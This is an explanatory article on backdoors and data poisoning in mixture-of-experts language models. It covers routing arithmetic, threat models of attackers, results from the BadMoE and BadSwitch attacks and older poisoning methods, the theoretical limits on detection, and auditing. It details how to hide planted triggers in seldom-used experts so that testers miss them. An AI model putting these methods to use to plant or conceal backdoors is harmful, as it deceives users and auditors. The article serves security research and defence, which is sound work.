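# Backdoors and data poisoning aimed at mixture-of-experts routing

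## How expert routing works and what a backdoor is

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network with several parallel sub-networks, called experts, in a layer. It runs only a few of them on each piece of input, and a small network called the router chooses which ones. Developers can therefore add parameters to a language model without a matching rise in the computation needed to run it. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger.

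Research on backdoors in neural networks goes back to at least 2017, but work on backdoors in mixture-of-experts language models is much more recent. This newer work starts from the concern that, if ordinary text seldom reaches certain experts, an attacker could tie the planted behaviour to those experts, and testers who use ordinary text might never see it. Routing may also help defenders. An auditor can log every choice the router makes, and behaviour confined to two of sixty-four experts may be easier to find and remove than behaviour spread through a whole network. Weighing these two arguments requires a detailed understanding of how routing works.

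### From a token to a weighted sum

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector that passes through a stack of layers. In a standard transformer, each layer has an attention step, which mixes information between tokens, followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A dense model runs all of its feed-forward parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model keeps the attention step but replaces the single feed-forward network with N parallel ones, called experts.

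The router is usually one matrix. Multiplying the token's vector x by this matrix gives a score $s_i$ for each expert, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_j}}$$

Under top-K routing the layer then runs only the K experts with the highest scores. If $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert i and $w_i$ its weight, the output of the layer is

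$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top-}K} w_i \, E_i(x)$$

In a layer with four experts and K = 2, the router might give a token scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and -1.0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1.11 and 0.37, with a sum of 11.58, so the probabilities are about 0.64, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03. Only experts 1 and 2 run, although experts 3 and 4 have 13% of the probability between them.

Models handle that missing share differently. In Mixtral, the softmax covers only the K highest scores, so the weights of the experts that run add up to one, with 0.73 for expert 1 and 0.27 for expert 2 (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024, *Mixtral of Experts*). *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (2024), which adapts Mixtral to Chinese, describes taking the softmax over all experts, selecting the top two and then renormalising. This gives the same weights because the common denominator cancels. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff,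 Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) and *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) give equations for their own models without renormalisation, so the two experts would keep their raw weights of 0.64 and 0.23.

The abrupt cut-off matters for attacks because a small change in the input can switch a token to a different expert. If the score of expert 3 rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the layer's output does not change under Mixtral's formula. If it rises to just over 1.0, expert 3 replaces expert 2, and its weight jumps from zero to about 0.27. Researchers call the total weight that the router assigns to a given group of experts for a token the group's routing mass. It limits how far altered experts in the group can directly move the layer's output. With the original scores, experts 2 and 3 together have a routing mass of 0.27, all of it from expert 2.

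Each layer has its own router and experts, so expert 5 in one layer is unrelated to expert 5 in the next, and every layer routes the token again. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of experts. Dai and colleagues calculate that a layer with 16 experts and K = 2 has 120 possible pairs, while a layer with 64 experts and K = 8 has 4,426,165,368 possible sets.

Despite their name, experts only sometimes specialise by subject. Jiang and colleagues found that Mixtral distributes physics-style papers in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy papers across its experts in nearly the same proportions, but always sends the indentation in code to the same experts. Muennighoff and colleagues, by contrast, report clear specialisation by domain and vocabulary in OLMoE.

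### Shared experts and the balancing of load

Some models add experts that run for every token whatever the router decides. Dai and colleagues introduced these shared experts in DeepSeekMoE to hold knowledge that all kinds of text need, so that the routed experts would not each have to learn it again. With S for the set of shared experts, the output becomes

$$y = \sum_{i \in S} E_i(x) + \sum_{i \in \text{top-}K} w_i \, E_i(x)$$

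The shared part has no router weight. Dai and colleagues tested how much it matters by switching off the one shared expert in a model with 2 billion parameters and letting each token use one more routed expert instead. The model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, rose from 1.808 to 2.414, though the amount of computation was the same. Muennighoff and colleagues found no benefit from shared experts in their own experiments and left them out of OLMoE. A shared expert doesn't help an attacker hide a backdoor, because every clean input passes through it.

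Unless training balances the load, a router can learn to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts then get most of the training and improve, so the router picks them even more often and the remaining experts learn little. Dai and colleagues cite this "routing collapse" as one reason for balancing the load. The other is that developers often spread the experts over several processors, where an expert that receives too many tokens delays the rest.

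The usual remedy is an extra term in the training objective. *LD-MoLE* (2025), a paper on a related form of routing, gives it as

$$L = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i \, P_i$$

where $F_i$ is the fraction of tokens in a training batch that go to expert i and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router assigns to it. With four experts and one expert per token, a perfectly even load gives 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If every token goes to a single expert with certainty, the value is 4. Training lowers this term along with the prediction error, so it pushes the router towards equal shares.

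The balancing term has a small weight. Muennighoff and colleagues multiply it by 0.01, and Dai and colleagues use 0.001 for their 16-billion-parameter model because they found that a higher value hurt performance without improving efficiency. Dai and colleagues also describe a version that balances the load between processors but allows uneven use of the experts on each processor. According to the review *DeepSeek* (2025), later DeepSeek models give each expert a bias term in the routing to balance the load.

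The load-balancing term averages expert use over the whole mixture of web pages, code and papers in a training batch, so it doesn't require equal use on any particular kind of text. A router can satisfy it while sending almost no film reviews to a given expert, as long as that expert receives enough other text.

### The models in the experiments

Most of the attack experiments use five models. For each, the table gives the number of experts and the share of tokens each routed expert would receive if the load were perfectly even. That share is K divided by the number of routed experts.

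| Model | Routed experts per layer | Routed experts run per token (K) | Shared experts | Even share per routed expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 2 | 0 | 25% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 0 | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 64 | 6 | 2 | 9.4% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 60 | 4 | 4 | 6.7% |
| Switch Transformer (base, 8 experts) | 8 | 1 | 0 | 12.5% |

Mixtral has 47 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token. OLMoE has 6.9 billion with 1.3 billion active, DeepSeek-MoE has 16.4 billion with 2.8 billion active, and the Qwen model has 14.3 billion with 2.7 billion active, according to its model card. Mixtral routes tokens in each of its 32 layers, and DeepSeek-MoE in all but the first of its 28, which is dense. Qwen's developers made the experts by cutting the feed-forward networks of an existing dense model into segments. *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (Zhao, Chen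 and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the BadSwitch attack, is the source for the layouts of the Qwen model and of Switch Transformer, which has 12 blocks with experts. It lists one shared expert for DeepSeek-MoE, but Dai and colleagues, who built the model, give two.

The differences in the table matter for the results. An attacker who alters two experts in a Mixtral layer has changed a quarter of them, and a random token has a fair chance of being routed to an altered one. In an OLMoE layer, two experts are about 3% of the total.

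All five models are small and old by the standards of 2026, though researchers still study routing in them. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026), for example, analyzes Mixtral. The mixture-of-experts design has spread. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), whose paper *BADMOE* describes an attack through seldom-used experts, say the architecture is "rapidly becoming the standard" for large language models, though they give no count. Muennighoff and colleagues (2024) had already named Google's Gemini 1.5 as a model that uses the design, and GPT-4 as one that reportedly does.

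### Backdoors, and how researchers score them

An attacker could tamper with a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative by inserting the same unusual word into 20 of its 2,000 training examples and changing their labels to "Positive". The other examples are unchanged, so the model still learns the task, but it also learns to associate the word with "Positive". After training, it labels a scathing review as negative, but labels the same review as positive if someone adds the word.

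The unusual word is the trigger. In an image model, the trigger can be a small patch of pixels. Adding or altering training examples in this way is data poisoning, and the share of altered examples is the poisoning ratio, here 1%. Backdoors and data poisoning overlap but are not the same. Someone with access to a model's weights can edit in a backdoor directly, and poisoned examples can also make a model worse in general, without a trigger. Poisoning ratios vary widely in the literature. Wang and colleagues poison 1% of the training examples, while Zhao and colleagues poison 50% in their main comparison, a proportion that hardly anyone could add unnoticed to another party's dataset.

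Two measures appear in almost every experiment. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output. For example, if the model labels 190 of 200 triggered negative reviews as positive, the rate is 95%. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

Attack success rate and clean accuracy mean little on their own. A model that answers "Positive" to everything has an attack success rate of 100%, but on a balanced test set its clean accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. Zhao and colleagues got a similar result when they applied an older poisoning attack to Switch Transformer on SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews. The attack success rate was 100%, but clean accuracy was 51%, so low that anyone using the model would almost certainly have noticed a problem.

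When measuring attack success, Wang and colleagues count only reviews whose true label differs from the attacker's target. Otherwise, a backdoor-free classifier that labelled every review correctly would have a 50% attack success rate on a balanced test set, because half the reviews are positive, which is the target label. They also train a second model on the same data without the poisoned examples. This gives a baseline for clean accuracy and separates the backdoor's effect on accuracy from the ordinary effects of further training.

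When a model writes free text, there is no single correct answer to score against, so Wang and colleagues have another language model grade the clean responses from 1 to 10. They count an attack as successful if the response to a triggered prompt contains a set word or phrase, such as a stock refusal. The resulting success rates measure how reliably a trigger produces a fixed output, but not whether a backdoor could produce subtler behaviour that depends on context.

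### Four kinds of attacker

The attackers in these experiments have very different levels of access, and a high success rate is less worrying when the attack requires more access. The best way to sort the experiments is by what the attacker controls.

An attacker may control only the training data, adding or altering examples in a dataset that someone else will use. The attacker does not see the resulting model's weights, though a public base model may give a good idea of them. Training determines which experts learn the link between trigger and output, and the attacker cannot directly control this.

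In a second scenario, a developer builds a large model from experts trained by several parties, one of which is hostile. The hostile party knows the weights of its own expert, but sees the router and the other experts only if the developer shares them. It does not control the router, which determines whether any tokens reach its expert.

The republisher has much more access. This attacker downloads an open model, alters the checkpoint (the saved file of weights) and uploads it again as a harmless or improved version. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind, with full access to a clean model's weights but no influence on its original training. The attacker can measure which experts a task uses, search for a trigger that the existing router sends to the chosen experts, and then train those experts and the attention steps, leaving the router and the other experts unchanged. The poisoned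 examples stay on the attacker's own machine. Wang and colleagues also cite work that identified a probable backdoor in a model on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing checkpoints, which gives the scenario some support outside the laboratory.

Finally, the attacker may run the software that serves the model. An operator sees the weights and can intervene on every request, for instance with a rule that detects the trigger and sends the token only to chosen experts. Zhao and colleagues imagine a company that offers a writing assistant for reviews and secretly sells favourable ratings to clients. Such a company could also rewrite the assistant's answers without a backdoor in the weights, so an attack that needs the operator's powers is little evidence of what might be hidden in a downloaded checkpoint.

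Only the operator can change the computation after release. The other three depend on standard inference, in which only the model's own router directs the tokens. Once the model is in use, they can only send it an input with the trigger or get someone else to do so.

### Seldom used on one task, or on anything

A republisher who wants to leave normal behaviour undisturbed will look for experts that normal inputs rarely reach. Expert usage is the share of tokens in a given set of texts for which the router selects the expert. Wang and colleagues estimate it from 200 clean examples of the task they mean to attack and pick two experts with the lowest usage. The papers call such experts "dormant" or "underutilized", but these terms can mislead, because an expert that is rarely used on one task may be used very heavily on another.

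One of their own tests shows how much an expert's use can vary between datasets. In a layer of OLMoE, where an even load would give each expert 12.5% of tokens, the router selected one expert for 4.5% of the tokens in Alpaca, a set of general instructions, ranking it 55th of 64. On SAMSum, a summarisation dataset, the router selected the same expert for 72.3% of tokens, more than any other in the layer. Another expert rose from 35th to second.

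If an expert were seldom used on any text, a defender could delete it with little effect on the model's performance. Load balancing makes such experts less likely, though measured usage is often still uneven. No finite test can establish that an expert is idle on all texts, because it may be used on texts outside the test. Claims about seldom-used experts therefore hold only for the texts on which usage was measured, and a defender who measures usage on different texts from the attacker's will identify different experts as suspicious.

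## What the arithmetic of routing implies

Suppose a republisher alters only two experts in one layer. The layer's output changes only for tokens that the router sends to an altered expert, by an amount that depends on how much that expert's output has changed and how much weight the router gives it. Wang and colleagues derive a bound from this, which both sides of the argument about hiding and auditing can use.

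### A bound on the direct effect

Let A be the set of altered experts and $\Delta_i(x)$ the difference between the new and old outputs of expert i on the same token vector x. The layer's output is a weighted sum, so the unaltered experts and any shared experts cancel when the old output is subtracted from the new one. The remainder is

$$\Delta y = \sum_{i \in A \,\cap\, \text{top-}K} w_i \, \Delta_i(x)$$

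The length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths. If D is the length of the largest change among the altered experts, and m is the routing mass on those experts, then

$$\|\Delta y\| \le D \, m, \qquad m = \sum_{i \in A \,\cap\, \text{top-}K} w_i$$

If the largest change is 4 and the routing mass is 0.05, the layer's output moves by at most 0.2. With a routing mass of 0.5, the limit is 2. In Mixtral, where the weights of the two selected experts sum to one, an expert has a weight of 0.05 when its score is about 2.9 below the other's, and 0.5 when the scores are equal. A trigger that closed that gap would raise the limit tenfold without any further change to the expert.

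The actual change can be much smaller than the limit. For example, if two altered experts each have a weight of 0.25 and their changes have length 4 and point in opposite directions, they cancel and have no direct effect, even though the routing mass is 0.5.

An attacker can also compensate for low routing mass with a larger change. To move the layer's output by 2 with a mass of 0.05, D must be at least 40. Wang and colleagues' measurements on DeepSeek-MoE show both factors. Across 500 pairs of prompts with and without the trigger, the trigger raised the share of tokens reaching one altered expert from 3.0% to 7.6%, and the typical size of that expert's output, when it ran, from 0.30 to 4.57.

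### What the bound leaves out

The formula holds the incoming vector x and the router's weights fixed. But BadMoE, Wang and colleagues' attack, also trains the attention steps, which process every token. This changes x before it reaches the router, so it can change both the routing and the outputs of experts the attacker did not modify. Routing mass does not limit this part of the attack.

The bound also covers only one layer. Later layers can amplify or cancel a small change, and even a small change can move a token across a later router's cut-off and send it to a different expert. Attention then passes information from the trigger's tokens to the tokens after them, so only a few tokens need to reach the altered experts.

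A large change in a layer also does not guarantee the output the attacker wants, because the change has to point in a direction that later layers turn into the chosen label or phrase. Wang and colleagues accept this and claim only that more routing mass allows more influence. The bound is most useful when the mass is close to zero, because it then rules out a large direct effect from expert changes of limited size.

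### Why a seldom-used expert is a good hiding place

Low usage makes an altered expert hard to detect in ordinary tests and also limits how much later training changes it. During fine-tuning, the gradient an expert receives from a token is multiplied by the expert's router weight. An expert that doesn't run receives no gradient from that token, and an expert with a weight of 0.05 receives a tenth of what it would at 0.5, other things being equal. Fine-tuning on clean data may therefore leave a rarely used expert much as the attacker left it.

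Wang and colleagues suggest this as a reason their backdoor in Mixtral survived clean fine-tuning, but the explanation is doubtful for that model. The two altered experts ran for 20% and 22% of clean tokens, not far below the even share of 25%, so they should have received plenty of corrections. The argument is stronger for OLMoE, where the altered experts ran for 1.9% and 0.3% of clean tokens, compared with an even share of 12.5%.

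### How much text it takes to reach an expert

The OLMoE expert with 0.3% usage is the rarest of the six in these measurements, and so the best case for an attacker who hopes that testers will miss it. If the router selects an expert for a share u of tokens, and the tokens are independent, the chance that n tokens all miss it is $(1-u)^n$. For 1,000 tokens this gives

$$0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$$

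A tester who runs 1,000 tokens, or a page or two of text, would miss the expert about 5% of the time. With 10,000 tokens, the chance of missing it falls below one in a trillion. Testers can easily run millions of tokens, so on this calculation the expert's low usage gives an attacker very little protection.

In practice, neighbouring tokens share more experts than independent routing would predict. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (Ranjan, Teru and colleagues, 2026) reports that in models with many small experts, adjacent tokens shared 20–45% of their experts, where independent routing would give 4–12%. Across eight models, the average overlap was 35% for adjacent tokens and 26% for tokens three positions apart. *A Spatio-Temporal Expert Prefetching Framework for Efficient MoE-based LLM Inference* (2026) reports a weaker effect, nearly twice the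 overlap expected from random routing. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that the selected experts switch at nearly every token. This can be consistent with the overlap findings, because two different sets of eight experts can still have three in common.

Overlap between the experts chosen for consecutive tokens makes an expert's selections cluster, with longer gaps between clusters. Ranjan and colleagues found an average overlap of 43% in one Qwen model with 128 experts per layer. If each selection of the rare expert has that chance of repeating at the next token, its selections come in runs averaging about 1.75 tokens. The three selections expected in 1,000 tokens then form about 1.7 runs, and the chance of seeing none is roughly $e^{-1.7}$, or 18%. This figure is rough because a rare expert may cluster more or less than the average one.

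The tester has a bigger problem when an expert's usage depends on the kind of text. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) finds that some routes through a model mostly process punctuation, while others handle people's names or verbs of speech such as "said". A long sample of computer code might contain almost no verbs of speech. Consider an expert that the router selects for 3% of tokens in one document out of ten and never in the other nine. Its overall usage is again 0.3%, but a tester who runs a single document of 1,000 tokens will miss it 90% of the time. With twenty unrelated extracts of 50 tokens each, the same amount of text, the tester will miss it only about 20% of the time. Adding variety therefore helps the tester more than adding text of the same kind.

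### Running an expert without eliciting its backdoor

Even a test that reaches every expert may miss a backdoor. The change $\Delta_i(x)$ depends on the incoming vector x, and an attacker can train the expert so that the change is large for triggered inputs and close to zero for others. If an ordinary token gives an altered expert a weight of 0.5, but the expert's output for that token has changed by only 0.01, the layer's output changes by at most 0.005. Similarly, software testers can run a line of code thousands of times without seeing a fault that occurs for only one input value.

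Wang and colleagues tested this by planting a backdoor in the two OLMoE experts that have low usage on Alpaca but the highest in their layer on SAMSum. The backdoored model's SAMSum summaries were as good as those of a model trained without poisoned examples, scoring 35.1 against 34.9 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. On Alpaca, the trigger still produced the attacker's output in 499 of 500 cases.

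Their other checks gave similar results. Three backdoored models each processed 2,464 inputs without a trigger, including code, long documents and text in 15 languages, and the attacker's phrase appeared once in the 7,392 runs. Forcing clean tokens through the altered experts did not produce the phrase. The coverage calculation therefore gives the chance that a test runs an expert, which is at best an upper limit on the chance that the test reveals a backdoor in it.

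### What an auditor gains

The formula for $\Delta y$ also helps a defender, because every term in it belongs to a particular expert. Restoring the original weights of the altered experts eliminates their direct contribution. Mixtral has only 256 experts across its 32 layers, so an auditor could switch off or replace each one in turn. If the backdoor is in two experts in the same layer and either can carry it alone, the auditor would have to test pairs. Mixtral has 28 pairs per layer, or 896 in all, while OLMoE has 2,016 per layer.

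These tests need a triggered input. Without one, the backdoor is inactive, so switching off the compromised expert produces no visible change. An auditor with a trusted reference model can compare weights instead, though ordinary fine-tuning also changes weights. If the attacker has also altered the attention layers, the experts may hold only part of the planted behaviour.

An attacker who relies on altered experts must also give them either substantial routing mass or a large change in output. An auditor can measure both, but the signal may be faint. In a prompt of 500 tokens, an OLMoE layer makes 4,000 expert selections. A two-token trigger that sends each token to two altered experts accounts for four of those selections, or 0.1%. Totals over a whole prompt, or over many prompts of which few contain the trigger, could easily hide this signal, so an auditor would do better to examine the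 routing token by token.

### Theoretical limits on detection

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient algorithm, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The proof covers any classifier when the auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs, and it assumes secure digital signatures exist. When the auditor can also see all the weights and the training data, the proof covers only two simple kinds of network built on random features, and it assumes that certain lattice and graph problems are hard. Neither construction uses experts, so this limit on detection applies with or without sparse routing.

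How well a backdoor stays hidden depends greatly on whether the auditor can see the weights. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, point out that anyone who inspects the weights can plainly see the signature-checking mechanism. Researchers have since tried to extend the stronger result, undetectability even to auditors who see the weights, to more realistic models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but it relies on a program-scrambling method that is still far too slow for practical use. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that even the honest models in that construction must contain scrambled circuits. Their own backdoors resist detection by an auditor with unlimited computing power, but the network's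 first layer must be a fixed random matrix. Their backdoor also lets its owner find very different inputs with nearly the same output, which is different from making the model produce a chosen answer.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, claim to prove that an auditor cannot efficiently distinguish a backdoored version of an ordinary pre-trained image classifier from a copy of the original with random noise added to its weights. Eggen and colleagues object that normal training would not produce this noisy copy. The objection matters for republished language models because their original checkpoint is often public, so an auditor can compare the suspect weights with the original. Eggen and colleagues offer a different attack on image classifiers, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable, and they assume that the auditor has no clean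 model for comparison.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a result that favours defenders when the attacker controls only the data. It considers backdoors whose trigger rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training can teach the model that rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and recover a good approximation of it, so an attacker cannot use this method to plant a rule too hard for the defender to learn. However, the defender needs representative examples of triggered inputs, which most auditors lack. Kaneko claims only that the defender can reconstruct the rule, which is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists or finding one input that activates it. The result does not cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights.

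Defenders may sometimes be able to remove a backdoor that they cannot detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that queries a suspect model on random inputs related to the one of interest and combines the answers, so that a few corrupted answers have little influence. The proofs require the correct answers to follow a simple mathematical pattern, such as being close to a linear or polynomial function. Open-ended text has no single correct answer and no known pattern of this kind, so the guarantees do not carry over directly to language models.

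## Experiments where the attacker controls only the data or one expert

The older poisoning methods, developed for dense models, ignore routing. If they also work on mixture-of-experts models, an attacker who controls only the training data can plant a backdoor without knowing anything about the experts, and an auditor has less reason to expect the backdoor to be in only a few experts.

### Older poisoning methods at a ratio of 1%

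Wang and colleagues ran four of these methods on Mixtral, OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE to compare them with BadMoE. BadNets (2017) uses a pair of unusual words as its trigger, VPI uses a company name, and Sleeper uses a phrase about the date. MTBA uses several triggers, as if several attackers were at work. All the triggers were two tokens long, and the researchers poisoned 1% of the training examples.

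Four of the six tasks are classification: short film reviews (SST-2), longer film reviews (IMDB), news topics (AGNews) and emotions in tweets (Twitter). In the other two, the model answers general instructions, and the attacker wants it to open with an insult or to refuse. The table gives the average attack success rate over three training runs, with clean accuracy on SST-2 in the third column. All figures are percentages.

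| Model | Method | SST-2 clean accuracy | SST-2 | IMDB | AGNews | Twitter | Insult | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | BadNets | 92.8 | 81.4 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 58.4 | 94.8 | 95.2 |
| Mixtral | VPI | 97.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.3 | 58.9 | 96.0 | 90.2 |
| Mixtral | Sleeper | 97.8 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 55.1 | 98.7 | 96.0 |
| Mixtral | MTBA | 52.8 | 96.0 | 9.3 | 24.1 | 47.8 | 7.0 | 30.7 |
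| OLMoE | BadNets | 86.5 | 99.2 | 42.6 | 93.0 | 53.7 | 91.8 | 95.8 |
| OLMoE | VPI | 89.8 | 99.8 | 97.1 | 99.7 | 53.4 | 94.8 | 97.3 |
| OLMoE | Sleeper | 97.5 | 100.0 | 98.1 | 95.2 | 39.8 | 96.7 | 98.0 |
| OLMoE | MTBA | 50.1 | 100.0 | 4.8 | 20.3 | 53.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | BadNets | 97.0 | 99.3 | 90.3 | 89.8 | 83.2 | 10.2 | 50.3 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | VPI | 97.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 91.1 | 85.9 | 90.8 | 97.5 |
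| DeepSeek-MoE | Sleeper | 96.9 | 100.0 | 58.6 | 82.7 | 90.3 | 86.7 | 98.8 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | MTBA | 94.4 | 96.5 | 3.5 | 41.7 | 86.3 | 0.2 | 1.3 |

Three of the four methods usually work. VPI is the most consistent, averaging at least 90% in every case except the tweets, and Sleeper reaches 99.2% to 100% on SST-2. On AGNews, the clean accuracy of every poisoned model is within about one percentage point of that of models trained without poisoned examples. On the insult and refusal tasks, the best older method comes within eight points of BadMoE on every model, and Sleeper slightly outperforms BadMoE on Mixtral's insult task.

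MTBA succeeds less than half the time in 13 of the 18 cases. Its success rates on SST-2 are high, but Mixtral and OLMoE have clean accuracies of only 52.8% and 50.1% on that dataset, close to guessing. A likely reason for the failures is that each trigger has too few examples, since the 20 poisoned examples in 2,000 are split among three triggers, or about seven each.

Results also vary widely between runs. Sleeper's average success rate of 58.6% for DeepSeek-MoE on IMDB has a standard deviation of 48.4 points over three runs. Since no run can exceed 100%, at least one must have succeeded less than 10% of the time. A republisher can train several models and upload the best, but an attacker who controls only the data gets one attempt, on someone else's training run.

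Strictly speaking, these are not pure data attacks. Wang and colleagues trained only the parts that BadMoE trains, including the low-usage experts it selects, to make the comparison fair. A real victim would decide which parts to train, and would have no reason to single out experts that the task rarely uses.

In a separate test on the insult task, Wang and colleagues came closer to ordinary poisoning by training all the experts instead of the selected two. With the BadNets trigger, the attack succeeded in 98.0% of cases on Mixtral and 100.0% on OLMoE, compared with 96.2% and 94.8% when they trained only the selected two. Poisoning therefore works without selecting experts, at least on this task.

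The lower pair of figures is for the BadNets trigger, which nobody designed to reach the two selected experts. In OLMoE, those two experts run only about once in total in an ordinary 50-token prompt, yet the backdoor still worked about 95% of the time. The attention layers, which the training also changed, may well produce much of the backdoor behaviour.

### The same methods at 50%

Zhao and colleagues applied BadNets and VPI to three models, poisoning half of the training examples. Each of the last two columns in the table shows clean accuracy followed by attack success rate, both in per cent.

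| Model | Task | Accuracy without attack | BadNets | VPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer | SST-2 | 86.3 | 51.0 / 100.0 | 51.0 / 100.0 |
| Switch Transformer | AGNews | 88.3 | 52.0 / 74.0 | 52.0 / 72.5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | SST-2 | 95.0 | 71.7 / 82.8 | 63.6 / 98.9 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | AGNews | 88.9 | 65.7 / 100.0 | 56.6 / 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | SST-2 | 71.7 | 48.5 / 98.9 | 61.6 / 98.0 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | AGNews | 63.6 | 27.3 / 100.0 | 27.3 / 100.0 |

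Clean accuracy fell in all twelve cases, by 10 to 36 points. Both groups tested BadNets with DeepSeek-MoE on SST-2, with almost the same success rates (99.3% and 98.9%), but clean accuracy was 97.0% in Wang and colleagues' experiment and 48.5% in Zhao and colleagues'. Wang and colleagues' backdoored model could therefore pass an ordinary accuracy test that Zhao and colleagues' would fail.

The high poisoning ratio probably causes part of the damage, because it skews the labels. If half of the SST-2 examples contain the trigger and are labeled "Positive", and half of the remaining examples are truly positive, then 75% of all training labels are "Positive". A model that always gave this answer would do fairly well in training without learning anything about the reviews or the trigger. At a poisoning ratio of 1%, only 50.5% of the labels would be "Positive". AGNews has four topics, so a model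 that always gave the attacker's topic would have a clean accuracy of about 25%, close to DeepSeek-MoE's 27.3%.

Skewed labels can't be the whole explanation. Zhao and colleagues varied the poisoning ratio on Switch Transformer during the first stage of their own attack, which fine-tunes the model on poisoned examples without restricting its routing. Clean accuracy on SST-2 was 86% at a ratio of 1%, 57% at 5% and 10%, and 85% at 30%. At 1% and 30%, the attack succeeded only 61% to 68% of the time. The model also learns a trigger in this stage, so this is not quite ordinary poisoning, but the erratic results suggest that training was unstable.

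The reference models also seem undertrained. DeepSeek-MoE scored 71.7% on SST-2 without an attack, while Wang and colleagues' clean version of the same model reached 97.8%. Zhao and colleagues' tests were apparently small, since nearly all their figures for Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-MoE in these tasks match whole numbers of correct answers out of 99 or 90. Tests of that size have a margin of error of up to about ten points. The drops in accuracy are mostly too large to be chance, but smaller differences between methods mean little.

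Results on free text varied more. On ELI5, a set of questions that call for long answers, the two methods' success rates ranged from 12% to 89%. VPI had the lowest rate, on Switch Transformer, though it left accuracy intact.

Experiments by Zhao and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues show that ordinary poisoning can work on mixture-of-experts models, but not whether sparse routing makes it easier or harder. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these models are particularly sensitive to poisoned examples, but their comparisons don't support this because they include no dense model of similar size with the same data and training. Wang and colleagues' main comparison has no dense model either.

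During fine-tuning on poisoned data, Zhao and colleagues recorded the gradients of individual experts, which measure how strongly and in what direction each example pushes an expert's weights. In the experts with the largest changes, triggered examples soon produced consistent gradients, while those from clean examples kept fluctuating. The researchers attribute this to the trigger being simple, and so easier to learn than the sentiment of a review. These gradients suggest that some experts take up more of the backdoor than others. But a strong push on an expert during training doesn't mean that the finished backdoor depends on it, and the experts' gradients don't show what the attention steps have learned.

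### Poisoning during pretraining

All these experiments fine-tune a finished model, including in the stage that Zhao and colleagues call "pretraining". Real pretraining uses an enormous collection of text, much of it from public web pages that an attacker could write or edit. An attacker could not realistically poison 1% of that text, which would mean ten million documents in a collection of a billion.

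The number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the training data. In October 2025, Souly and co-authors reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet it needed no more poisoned documents. The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish after the trigger, so the result may not extend to more complex behaviour.

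Souly and co-authors pretrained only dense models. They found a similar pattern when fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is also dense, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose architecture OpenAI has not disclosed. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the pretraining experiment on a mixture-of-experts model.

The result of such a repeat is hard to predict. If a router in OLMoE spread the tokens of 250 poisoned documents evenly over its experts, each expert would process an eighth of them, the equivalent of 31 documents, and the attacker might need more documents. But a router tends to send similar tokens to the same experts, so a few experts might process the trigger nearly every time it occurs and learn it as quickly as a dense network would. The attention steps would process all 250 documents in either case. OLMoE would suit the experiment because its developers have released the training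 data and code.

### Triggers in image patches

Mixture-of-experts models for images cut each picture into square patches and treat each patch much as a language model treats a token, so different patches of the same picture can go to different experts. Chan, te Lintelo and Picek (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Patch-based Mixture of Experts*, tested several kinds of trigger on such models and examined what influences the selection of patches. They later renamed the paper *BadPatches*, after an attack that takes into account how patches are routed. The fullest version covers four vision models.

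To exploit the routing, an attacker has to know something about how the model routes patches. The data alone would not reveal this, but an attacker who expects the victim to start from a public model could study that model first.

The trigger's position matters because the model divides the picture into a grid of patches. A 224-by-224-pixel picture has 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A 16-by-16-pixel trigger aligned with the grid fills one patch, so the router scores a vector that initially contains only the trigger. If the attacker shifts the trigger eight pixels across and eight down, it covers a quarter of each of four patches. The router then scores four vectors that are each three-quarters ordinary picture, and it may send them to the experts that would have processed those patches anyway.

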